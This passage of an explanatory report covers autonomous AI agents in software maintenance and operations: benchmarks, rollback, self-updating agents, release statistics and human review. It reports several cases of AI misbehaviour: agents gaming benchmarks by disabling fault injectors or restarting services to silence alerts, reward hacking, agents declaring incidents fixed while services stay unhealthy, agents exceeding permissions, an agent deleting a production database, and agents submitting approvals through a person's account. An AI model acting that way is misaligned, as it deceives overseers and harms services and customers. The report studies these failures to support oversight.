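| 3. Grooming | 4 hours | Removes duplicates and chooses how to fix each item |
| 4. Fixing | Hour, plus a long nightly run | Changes code in an isolated working copy |
| 5. Operations | 2 hours | Watches the other lanes and restores them after an outage |
| 6. Quality | 2 hours | Checks the results and reopens failed tickets |
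| 7. Specifications | 4 hours | Checks that documents still match the code |

Before the fixing lane reads any code, it moves the ticket from "To Do" to "In Progress", so that no other agent takes it. The lane then has 45 minutes to finish, or two hours at night. If time runs out, the system deletes the working copy and puts the ticket back in "To Do". An agent that crashes may leave its ticket "In Progress", so the operations lane issues a warning after four hours and a critical alert after ten.

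A confidence score determines how far an item can go without a person. At 0.83 or above, an item in an approved category may be eligible for automatic merging. Between 0.50 and 0.83 a person reviews it, and below 0.50 it returns to intake. The word "confidence" is misleading here, because the score measures how similar two pieces of text are:

s = 0.6 × SM + 0.4 × J

SM compares the two texts character by character, and J is the share of their distinct words that appear in both. For the requests "Lock account after 5 wrong passwords" and "Lock account after 50 wrong passwords", SM is 0.99 and J is 0.71 (five of the seven distinct words match). The score is about 0.88, which is above the threshold, although the second request would make the lockout nearly useless. A score like this is good for finding duplicate tickets but is weak evidence that a fix is right. The system also has other checks,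 including tests, security scans and a compulsory human review of any AI-written change longer than 200 lines.

Calboreanu also analyses 19 ways the pipeline could fail, such as two agents claiming the same ticket, a process hanging, or the connection to Jira dropping during a fix, and gives a detection and recovery method for each. Two reviewers rated seven of the 19 as critical and none as catastrophic. But the list consists almost entirely of faults in the pipeline itself, and omits wrong fixes that pass every check and fixes that delete customers' data.

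When something fails, the system has six recovery steps:

1. Delete the working copy and retry at once.
2. Replay the log of completed actions from the last checkpoint.
3. Retry with increasing delays.
4. After three failures in a row, trip the circuit breaker.
5. Mark the run as stalled and keep all the evidence.
6. If Jira was down, send it the saved updates once it returns, oldest first and at most 20 calls per run.

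All of the first 152 runs ended in a state the system could handle, and it never posted the same result to Jira twice. This is decent evidence that the pipeline shuts down cleanly, but a run can do that without fixing anything. People have reviewed the designs of the locks and the outage mode, but the locks have never had to handle agents competing for the same ticket, and the outage mode has never had to handle a real Jira outage.

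The ten security tickets are the best evidence of actual repairs. Calboreanu counts six as completed autonomously.

| Tickets | Counted as | What the record lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 and 6 | Autonomous | A dependency scan or a script that checks the code for known patterns |
| 3 and 5 | Autonomous | A person edited the code |
| 7 and 8 | Manual | A person made a design decision |
| 9 and 10 | Closed by policy | A policy decision |

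Calboreanu discloses the human edits to tickets 3 and 5 but counts both tickets as autonomous because the pipeline assigned the work and verified the result. At most four of the ten tickets were autonomous in the ordinary sense. The record for those four lists only tools that look for problems, so it doesn't show an agent writing any fixes. This fits Calboreanu's description of the AI as coordinating existing tools and human decisions.

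### Diagnosing and repairing a live service

Site reliability engineers find and fix the causes of failures in live services, and researchers have tested agents on this work since at least 2025. In *ITBench* (2025), agents resolved only 11.4% of site reliability incidents. *AIOpsLab* (2025) scored detection, diagnosis and repair as separate problems.

Clark and colleagues report that both benchmarks had loopholes. Agents could find and switch off the programs causing the faults. In ITBench, they could also "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting parts of the service, which silenced the alert without removing the defect.

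Newer benchmarks are stricter. *SREGym* runs 90 failures in working test systems and requires a written diagnosis before the repair. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) tests only diagnosis. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent no notice when a fault begins and keeps adding new faults. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) counts a repair only if it survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, leaves protected data intact and stays within the agent's permissions.

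| Test | What agents face | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | One incident at a time | 38% to 73% | 40% to 79% |
| Artificial Analysis and IBM | Evidence from an incident | Below 50% | Not tested |
| Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 0% to 49% | 0% to 2.4% |
| Fu and colleagues | One incident, and the repair must last | Not graded | 26% to 59%, by model |

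The studies used different models as well as different tests. Clark and colleagues used models from early 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and Tian and colleagues used inexpensive models. Fu and colleagues used much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had the best result, 64.3%, at one of its settings.

Agents can repair a fault without understanding it. STRATUS, a multi-agent system built for operations work, had the highest repair rate in *SREGym*, at 78.5%. It undoes a failed repair and tries another. It got both the diagnosis and the repair right in only 54.8% of runs, so about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Some agents corrected themselves when the failure persisted, while others matched a symptom to a familiar remedy. Such repairs may be enough to restore service, but someone still has to find the cause of the failure.

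Fu and colleagues cite a study called R2Act, in which agents chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

Unfamiliar causes and distractions usually made the agents worse. When Clark and colleagues added brief, unrelated faults, every agent's diagnosis rate fell, because agents tended to pursue the first plausible problem they saw. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, such as retry storms and faulty hardware, agents got both parts right in 10% to 28% of runs without those distractions. With them, Claude Code rose from 28% to 49%, while the others stayed below 20%. Claude Code's rise may be due to chance, since each figure is based on 39 runs. In one test with occasional disk errors, neither of the two agents examined suggested checking the disk in any run.

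*SRE-Marathon* most closely resembles a bad day in production, with about six faults active at once on average. A harness starts the agent every two minutes with the accumulated alerts. Agents grouped the alerts fairly well and often noticed a fault within about three minutes, but they almost never repaired one. A fixed set of rules that used no AI had the highest repair rate, at 2.4%. When four of the methods ran on Kimi K2.5, customers had 24% to 50% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had acted. The same four methods reduced the harm when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

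This test is deliberately harsh. The benchmark removes each fault after only four to twelve minutes, which would be too short for many human engineers as well. In easier runs with five faults, one agent handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test.

### Knowing when a repair is finished

The stronger models in *Incident-Arena* usually found the right action quickly, with a median time to the first correct change of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of runs the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but 41% of those runs still failed.

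In about half of these failures, the agent declared the incident over while the service was still unhealthy. A backlog of delayed jobs might still be draining, for example, or the fault might have left duplicate records that nobody had cleaned up. In nearly all the others, the agent failed a safety check, often because it changed something again after fixing it. Runs passed 70% of the time when the agent made no further changes after the full fix, and 53% of the time when it did.

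Across eight models, going from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and multiplied the cost by 2.3. It may be better for an orchestrator, rather than the agent, to decide when to close an incident. The orchestrator could keep the incident open and block further changes until the measurements have stayed healthy under normal traffic for a set time.

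Most of these tests have no human comparison, but Fu and colleagues cite one from DBA-Bench, a benchmark of database faults. Human administrators safely repaired the faults in 93.4% of its scenarios, while the best automated system did so in 17.9%.

Cloud companies now sell agents for this work, including Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. None of the benchmarks in the table tested either agent, so a customer can't infer either product's success rate from these results.

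The results suggest that agents should need approval to make changes but not to read, as long as passwords and customer records stay hidden. Agents need to read a lot to diagnose a fault, and reading can't make the outage worse. Changes are riskier. In 448 of the 1,948 failed runs in *Incident-Arena*, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change or pushed a permitted one past its limit.

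Jarmak describes a suitable arrangement for handling a failed release. The agent can read the logs, the configuration and the running version but can't alter them. To roll back, it submits a request that names the service, the target revision and the expected effect. A person or a fixed policy approves that one operation, and the agent's extra access then expires. Deleting data, replacing credentials and changing access rules each need their own approval, even during an outage. A fixed policy could reasonably approve rolling back to the last healthy version if the release hadn't changed any data, since waiting for a person would prolong the outage.

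### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback doesn't reverse what the newer program did while it was running, as with the accounts wrongly marked "disabled" in the lockout example.

| Effect | Why the old version doesn't fix it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | It has no copy of the data | Backups the agent can't delete, and a delay before deletion |
| A payment | The money has already moved | An idempotency key beforehand, a refund afterwards |
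| A changed database structure | It expects the old structure | Adding new fields first and removing old ones much later |
| A sent email | The customer already has it | A short delay before sending, or a correction |
| An exposed password | Someone may have copied it | Replacing the password |

Changes to a database's structure are easy to misjudge because the problem may appear only after a rollback. If a release renames the field "failed_logins" to "login_failures", the old version will still look for "failed_logins" after a rollback, and every login will fail. A safer plan uses three releases. The first adds the new field and keeps both up to date, the second starts reading the new one, and the third removes the old field a few weeks later. The team can reverse either of the first two without breaking logins.

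Restoring a backup also erases valid data recorded since the backup was made. If a bug starts corrupting orders at 10:00 and the team restores the 09:00 backup at noon, it loses three hours of genuine orders. A log of every change lets the team correct only the damaged records. Agents often neglect to repair the data. In 507 of the failures in *Incident-Arena*, the duplicate or inconsistent records created by the fault remained at the end.

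When an effect can't be reversed directly, engineers plan a compensating action, a new step that makes up for the earlier one. Jarmak gives the example of a deployment that reserves servers, moves traffic to them and updates an inventory. If the inventory update fails, the workflow has to move the traffic back before it releases the servers, or customers' requests will go to machines that no longer exist. One program should keep the record of the whole sequence, because no single service has access to the status of every step.

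A compensating action, such as a refund, doesn't undo every effect of the original action. The customer gets the money back but may have gone overdrawn while waiting for it. The refund request can also time out, so it needs its own idempotency key to prevent a retry from paying the customer twice.

### When a system changes its own instructions

Agents can also respond to failures by changing themselves. After several slow runs, a coding agent might add a line to its own instructions: "Run only the tests for the files you changed." It would finish sooner but stop noticing when its changes broke something elsewhere. Because the application's code would stay the same, a pipeline that tests only code changes could miss the new instruction.

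*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes treating each update an agent generates for itself as a release. The agent may suggest any update, but the system freezes the suggestion as a candidate and compares it with the current version on new tasks that were not used to create it. The candidate must clearly improve at least one chosen measure, such as speed, without getting much worse on any protected one, such as the share of changes that break other features. It must also pass fixed rules on permissions and spending, then run as a canary release before it becomes permanent.

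The systems compare each update's protected measures with those of a fixed reference version. If they compared each update with the previous version instead, ten updates could each lose an acceptable two points and together lose twenty.

The grader is another weak point, because a candidate might change how the agent describes its work and so earn better marks for the same quality. Lonkar has a more trusted method, such as human judges, mark a separate sample of tasks to measure how far the ordinary grader favours the candidate. The test then uses a cautious estimate of the improvement:

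L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − b − √(8 ln(1/e) / m)

d is the average gain on n test tasks, b is the grader's average bias in the candidate's favour on m other tasks, and the square-root terms allow for chance. The candidate passes a measure if L reaches the threshold set in advance. The permitted error rate e shrinks with every new candidate, because a system that tries enough changes will eventually find one that looks good by luck.

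In simulations with a strongly biased grader, a test that ignored the bias adopted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while Lonkar's test adopted none. Lonkar has not tried it on a real agent.

The method needs a great deal of data. Suppose a test uses two measures, requires a gain of 5 points out of 100, and allows an overall error rate of 5%. With 5,000 tasks in each sample and an unbiased grader, the first candidate would need a measured gain of about 18 points to pass. With 100 tasks in each, it would need 99. Few software teams could find 10,000 new tasks for every edit to a prompt, let alone have people mark half of them. Most would probably have to use a less strict test or limit agents to a few large updates.

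Changes that people make to these systems raise the same problem. Calboreanu switched from GPT-5.4 to Claude partway through the study, and the fixing lane's instructions went from version 3.5.0 to 3.7.0 while the paper was being written. Calboreanu acknowledges that switching models makes earlier and later results hard to compare.

The canary also needs rules that an ordinary release does not. The candidate must not update itself during the trial, because the system would then be monitoring a version that nobody had tested. If the trial fails, restoring the old instructions may not be enough, because the candidate may have saved notes in the agent's long-term memory. Lonkar recommends keeping a snapshot of that memory and rehearsing the restoration before the canary starts.

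## What has to be measured before such a system is trusted?

Before a team lets agents merge or release changes unattended, it needs to know how often they will make mistakes and how much harm each mistake will do. Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to find, but a high score doesn't mean a company could merge the same share of a model's changes unread. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) lists a score of 92.2% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built on real issues in open-source projects. The benchmark gives an agent the code as it stood before the fix and runs tests on the agent's solution.

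### What a test score leaves out

Some of the benchmark tests are faulty. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one leading model did not solve consistently, and Bhati reports that 59.4% of them had serious problems in the tests or the task description. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken too, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation. Some tests check for details missing from the task description, and others pass incomplete fixes.

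If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. In some cases a weak test probably accepted an incomplete fix. In others the model may have remembered the project's real fix from its training data, which is a risk with any public project.

A change can also pass sound tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, measures this by asking open-source maintainers what they would require before merging. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR experiments in which models that scored high on older benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers would not accept.

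One of their own tasks shows how this happens. The agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The text on the screen is the same either way, so a test of the output passes. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, the file will contain only the first line of each long warning. Under the task's criteria, this is a reason to refuse the change.

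In June, Opus 4.8 led the FrontierCode benchmark with 34.3% on its 100 main tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 45.5%. A solution scores zero if it breaks any essential requirement and otherwise earns a share of the points, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have met every essential requirement. The standard also seems stricter than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found cases the original had missed.

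Agents sometimes pass tests without doing the work. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long tasks, in which 13.8% of runs included reward hacking, where the agent exploits the checks instead of solving the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a run scores zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. A company's own tests are probably easier to exploit than a benchmark's, because agents can usually read them and often wrote them.

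Tests that agents write are also weak. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write test suites for 165 open-source applications from written specifications, then ran the suites on versions of the programs with planted faults. The best agent's tests caught 55% of the faults, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40%. Giving the agents a working copy of the program made no difference, so the difficulty was in choosing what to test. If the best agent's suite were a team's only check before merging, almost half of these faults would reach the shared code.

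Even a perfect test suite would not show whether the request made sense. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveys 26 public coding benchmarks on which six AI companies reported results for new models in the year to October 2026. In 24 of them, every task specifies the required behaviour in advance, and none of the 26 has documentation describing tasks that involve judging whether the required behaviour is sound.

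### From one change to a long project

Newer benchmarks are closer to real work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 change requests that working engineers wrote for large, unfamiliar codebases. The median request is 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds and clarifies requirements as the work proceeds, as a user does after trying a first version. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), agents extend their own code over 5 to 15 rounds, and the tests for earlier requirements still apply.

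| Source | What the agent does | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Makes a change to maintainers' standards | 45.5% |
| Pigott | Makes a large change in an unfamiliar codebase | 67.3% |
| Feng and colleagues | Builds a feature while the requirements change | 72.1% |
| *EvoCode-Bench* | Extends its own code for 5 to 15 rounds | About 50% |
| Bhati, on SWE-Marathon | Works on one very long task | 30% or less |

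The scoring rules differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty. Pigott also kept only tasks that were hard for current models, so 67.3% understates how well agents do on ordinary requests.

Consistency may matter more than average performance. Pigott ran seven models five times each, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit every time. Jarmak points out that repeated trials can answer different questions, and that a team should choose the one that matches its use. Someone who picks the best of five drafts needs only one success, but a team that releases five changes without reviewing them needs all five to succeed. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, at least one of five attempts almost always succeeds, but all five succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of 34 projects, such as rewriting git in Zig, with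 runs of up to 20 hours. It reports the best and worst of five runs as well as the average.

Longer projects give agents more chances to fail. In *EvoCode-Bench*, the pass rate by round five was less than half that of round one. Part of that decline occurs because one failed round ends the attempt. An agent with a constant 84% chance of passing each round would show about the same drop (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50), even if its code never got worse. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher on single rounds that started from a correct solution. But testing single rounds also removes the rule that a failure ends the attempt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the harm from the agents' own earlier code.

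*SWE-CI* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a decline. For most models, changes broke previously passing tests more often as maintenance went on, although each one broke fewer tests. The paper suggests that agents finish the easy requirements early and resort to trial and error on the rest. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) explains why a single test misses such problems. Every design decision has to allow for requirements that nobody knows yet, so a poor one may do no visible harm until someone extends the code.

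Across the twelve models that Feng and colleagues tested, only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two corrections. A person who reports a fault to an agent should therefore expect to report it again, and test scores don't include the time this takes.

Scores also depend on the harness and the environment, and *Position* (2026) argues that changing either can move a score about as much as a new model generation does. A published result is therefore a reason to try a system, but the team still has to measure its own setup on its own work.

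### Six measures from live use

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change failure rate | Share of releases that cause a fault needing a fix or rollback | Splitting the same work into more releases lowers it |
| Revert rate | Share of merged changes that someone later undoes | Engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead |
| Time to restore | Time from the start of a fault until the service is healthy | An average hides the worst outage |
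| Severity of harm | Customers affected, money or data lost, and whether the loss is permanent | Severe cases are rare, so a quiet year proves little |
| Attempts to exceed permissions | Blocked actions per thousand tasks | Very broad permissions leave almost nothing to block |
| Human minutes per change | All the time people spend on the work, divided by the number of released changes | It falls when people stop reading |

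The change failure rate is the easiest metric to improve without reducing outages. A team with 100 releases and 5 outages has a rate of 5%. If agents split the same work into 500 releases and still cause 5 outages, the rate falls to 1%, but customers are no better off. Reporting the number of outages next to the rate makes it clear that they haven't decreased.

Time to restore depends on when the team starts counting. If a bug shows wrong prices for three weeks and an engineer fixes it five minutes after the first complaint, the measured time could be either three weeks or five minutes. An agent that restarts a service to silence an alert can also record a short restore time while the defect remains.

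Blocked actions are a useful warning, but a low count doesn't show that the agents are safe. The agent at PocketOS used a valid token to delete a database, so the host's permission system didn't block the deletion. A high count may only mean that agents keep trying to download a library that the sandbox blocks. Someone therefore has to sort the blocked attempts by what would have happened if they had succeeded.

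Human minutes should include time spent writing the request, reviewing, dealing with rejected attempts and repairing faults. Bhati cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of the author's active time between sending an average change for review and submitting it. If a person takes 10 minutes to approve each agent-written change, but one in twenty causes a fault that takes six hours to repair, each change takes an average of 28 minutes of human time (10 + 360 ÷ 20).

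### What field studies have found

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect, because early users were already more productive.

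The company reached its target in the tenth month. With strict controls for anything that affected everyone in a given month, AI use accounted for a 1.5-fold rise. Revert rates and fixes after merging stayed flat, even though the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored by the end.

This is good evidence that output can increase without a larger share of bad changes. But if merges double and the revert rate stays the same, twice as many changes are reverted. The data came from GitHub and the AI tools' logs, which would not show an outage that engineers ended by changing a setting. The load on each reviewer doubled. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it placed no limit on AI spending.

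The earlier figures, which showed commits up 180% and releases up only 30%, come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people with no recorded tool may now use one privately. Among developers who adopted every generation of tool, lines of code rose about 17-fold, pull requests rose 150% and the number of projects they worked on rose 50%.

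Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. For a single stage in which both have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the numbers simple), output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent on getting it released, and all three start at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises to 1.24. With unlimited code, it would reach only 1.26. Under these assumptions, a team whose agents already write nearly three times as much code would gain almost nothing from more of it until review or release became faster.

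The 30% figure applies to numbered versions that developers publish on GitHub, so it misses companies that deploy every merged change and most internal business software. The study also found that in four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose but their total use in the first three months did not, so a team could release more often without building much that people want.

Reverts in public projects varied by agent. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, of which people opened 4,027 and five agents opened the rest, and checked whether each merged pull request was reverted within 90 days.

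| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Share with a revert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. These differences may not reflect code quality, because users chose which agent got which job. The comparison group of people came from 810 projects, which contained only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests, so at least 8,000 of Codex's came from other projects. The method also counts as a revert any later commit that touches the same main file and has a message that looks like a revert. Such a commit might undo someone else's change, and the paper describes no check for this. The data end in July 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents, but they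 are still a good reason to avoid a single failure rate for "AI-written code".

DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. According to Bhati, organisations that used more AI made more changes but had less stable delivery. The survey can't show that AI caused the instability. It also doesn't necessarily conflict with the flat revert rate that He and colleagues found. They studied only one company, and failed releases can increase without more reverts if engineers repair faults in other ways.

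### How many clean releases are enough?

None of the 152 runs of the Jira-based pipeline ended in an unrecoverable state. Calboreanu counts each run as a success and gives a 95% interval of 97.6% to 100% for the true success rate. The same calculation applies to any series of runs without a failure.

If each release fails with probability p, and one failure doesn't affect the next, the chance of n clean releases in a row is

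(1 − p)ⁿ.

If runs fail independently, each with a probability of 2.4%, the chance of 152 successes in a row is 2.5%. This failure rate corresponds to the lower end of Calboreanu's interval, a success rate of 97.6%. A perfect record over 152 runs is therefore compatible with a system that fails about once in every 42 runs.

Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that fewer than one release in a thousand fails. It needs enough clean releases that a system with exactly that failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing them:

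0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

That is about 3,000 clean releases. (Calboreanu's interval allows 2.5% at each end, a stricter standard that would require about 3,700.) As a rule of thumb, n clean releases put the failure rate below about 3/n. To support the same claim, the company needs about 4,700 releases in total if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

A good system can easily miss this target. One that fails once in 2,000 releases, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 releases without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Teams should account for this when they choose a threshold, or they may reject a system that is better than the people it would replace.

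The calculation also assumes that the team notices every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the company needs about 6,000 releases with no detected failure. Recent releases may not count yet, because some faults take weeks to appear.

The releases must also resemble the work the agents will do next. Suppose 2,900 of the 3,000 were wording changes and 100 altered a database. The record would show that the failure rate is below 0.1% for that mixture, but only that it is below about 3% for database changes alone.

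### When the earlier record stops applying

A service with 150 releases a week would need 20 weeks to collect data on 3,000 releases. Claude Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode when Cognition introduced the benchmark in June, and Opus 5.5 led the benchmark's new version when it came out 20 weeks later. A team that kept up with the best model would therefore have switched models before its evidence was complete.

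A new model may be better on average and still fail on a kind of change that the old one handled. A model's score on one set of tasks also doesn't reliably predict its score on another. SWE-2 scored higher than Grok 4.7 on FrontierCode 1.1 (50.0% to 47.6%) but lower on the harder tasks of version 2.0 (23.9% to 28.6%). A team that chose SWE-2 based on the earlier results could have picked the weaker model for its new work.

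A changed prompt, new tools or looser permissions can have a similar effect. For example, an instruction to run fewer tests may affect every later code change. The record of 3,000 releases is still some evidence after such a change, but it no longer supports the same claim about the new system. The team can replay a sample of finished work with the new version, compare the results and start a new count for live releases. It should also avoid changing the model, the prompt and the type of task in the same week, because it would not know which one had caused a new fault.

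### Failures too rare to count

Counting failures in ordinary releases is too slow a way to measure the risk of a rare disaster. To show that agents destroy a production database less than once in 100,000 releases, a team would need about 300,000 releases without such a failure, which would take 38 years at 150 releases a week. The team can learn more by creating dangerous situations on purpose, as Wang and colleagues did when they rebuilt real incidents offline.

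Suppose about one job in 1,000 leaves a stray production credential within an agent's reach, as happened at PocketOS. The team puts a harmless imitation in 59 test jobs, and the agent never uses it. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, the team has 95% confidence that the agent would misuse such a credential less than 5% of the time. The risk per job is then below 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. Showing this through ordinary work would take about 60,000 jobs without misuse.

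This result covers only one hazard, and it depends on realistic tests and a decent estimate of how often the hazard occurs. The team needs separate tests for links to live folders, planted instructions, misleading names and any near misses in its own records. It should also vary the wording and the available commands, because an agent that avoids a mistake in one form may still make it in another.

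The recovery system also needs to be tested with deliberate crashes, because a year without crashes would not show whether it works. Jarmak describes five points at which to kill an agent's process, from before it starts work to after its result is safely stored. At each point, the team checks whether the replacement agent recognises what has already happened and avoids repeating it.

### Widening permission in steps

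Like *Soei*, Jarmak recommends widening authority separately for each class of action. Authority in each class increases one step at a time, and evidence from one class doesn't count toward another. A good record on wording changes would not help an agent gain permission to alter a database. Some actions would always need a person's approval.

For the company with the login page, the route could look like this:

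1. **Shadow running.** The agent decides whether it would release each change, but a person makes the real decision without seeing the agent's answer. After 300 decisions with no bad release among the agent's choices, the team can put its error rate below about 1%.
2. **Low-risk tasks.** The agent gets permission to release changes that a rollback fully reverses, such as the wording of the lockout message. It doesn't get permission to change the number of attempts or the accounts table.
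3. **A fixed threshold.** Before the trial, the team writes down what counts as a failure, how many releases it will examine and how many failures it will accept. A faulty sentence in a help message might justify a limit of one in a hundred, while a change to who can log in needs a much lower one.
4. **Automatic withdrawal.** The agent loses the permission when failures pass a set limit, without waiting for a meeting.

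Shadow running is safe, but it leaves some of the agent's decisions untested. If the person rejects a change that the agent would have released, nobody finds out how the change would have behaved in production, so the team has to judge whether the person was right. The agent also never has to respond to problems caused by its own release, such as a canary that starts to fail.

The team has to set the threshold in advance because a team that keeps testing can eventually get the result it wants. Suppose the rule is 300 clean releases in a row, and the count restarts after every failure. A system that fails once in a hundred releases has a 4.9% chance of passing on each attempt. Over twenty attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 63%. The team should count every failure during the trial, unless it has fixed the cause and treats the repaired system as a new one.

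A rule for withdrawing an agent's permission has to balance false alarms against missed problems. If the accepted failure rate is 1%, the team might withdraw permission after four failures in the latest 100 releases. An agent that still fails 1% of the time would reach that limit in about 2% of 100-release sets, compared with about 74% for an agent whose failure rate had risen to 5%. A severe failure, such as any permanent loss of customer data, should end the permission at once. In Calboreanu's system, a setting can raise or lower autonomy for one family of tasks, so a problem with security tickets need not stop other work.

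Withdrawing an agent's permission has to remove its actual access. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection while the action remains possible. The team can test its withdrawal rule by recording four staged failures and checking whether the deployment service refuses the agent's next release.

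## Which decisions still need people, and can they keep up?

A company that says people oversee its agents may mean that someone chose the goal, or only that someone clicked "approve" at the end. Oversight covers at least six jobs, and agents can take over one without taking over the others.

| Job | What someone decides about the login lockout | What adds to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | How many locked-out customers to accept for each break-in stopped | More requests |
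| Approving a plan | Whether to add a database field or reuse an old one | More designs |
| Reviewing code | Whether the code does what the plan describes | More changed code |
| Authorising a release | Whether the evidence is good enough to expose customers to it | More releases |
| Watching the live service | Whether a jump in failed logins is an attack or a bug | More incidents |
| Answering for the result | What the company owes the customers it locked out | More harm |

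Agents increase the work in some of these jobs more than in others. A company whose agents write ten times as much code has ten times as much to review, but not ten times as many goals to set, so people usually fall behind on code review first. Each review also seems to take longer. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. Anthropic reached 17,000 merges a day in early September. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 350 people working full time.

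Watching the live service also becomes more work. Honeycomb reports that its incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes, so each change was about as safe as before, but on-call engineers had more incidents to handle.

A reviewer can also do several of these jobs with one click. The company in the essay *Judgment is all you need* uses continuous deployment for most changes, so a reviewer who lets one of them merge also authorises its release, whether or not they were thinking about customers. Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsement (accepting a particular change) from accountability (being responsible for the code afterwards). A team can be accountable for a change that nobody clearly endorsed.

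### Who approved the changes at Bashi AI?

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Manji, the technical lead, worked with two software engineers and ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some sessions wrote code, one assigned work and merged it, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. The sessions mostly used Manji's GitHub account because no agent had its own.

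The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji links 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, and the other 428 came from his account, which his agents nearly always used to open pull requests.

From 3 October, GitHub required every merge into the main branch to have approval from an account other than the author's and to pass the required tests, both on the exact revision being merged. Manji rechecked both conditions from GitHub's records, leaving out merges by a bot that updates libraries, and found that all 263 merges met them. But for 71 of the 263 (27%), the only qualifying approval was one an agent had submitted through his account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had helped build it. GitHub's record showed two people agreeing on these 57 changes, although one agent had helped build each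 change and another had submitted the approval.

Manji decided some of the 71 merges himself and had an agent pass on his decision, and he left the decision on others to the agent. He didn't note which, and GitHub's record looks the same either way because it contains only an account, a revision, a verdict and a time. The saved transcripts of the agents' sessions show which session sent the command but not who made the decision, so nobody can now tell which merges he decided.

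The other 192 merges had an approval from one of the engineers' accounts, and 185 of those changes came from Manji's account. He had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so he couldn't check whether agents had submitted any of those approvals too. One engineer told him that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and then the engineer checked the findings and decided. A person still made the decision, but checking an agent's findings is different from reading the code, and the record doesn't show which the engineer did.

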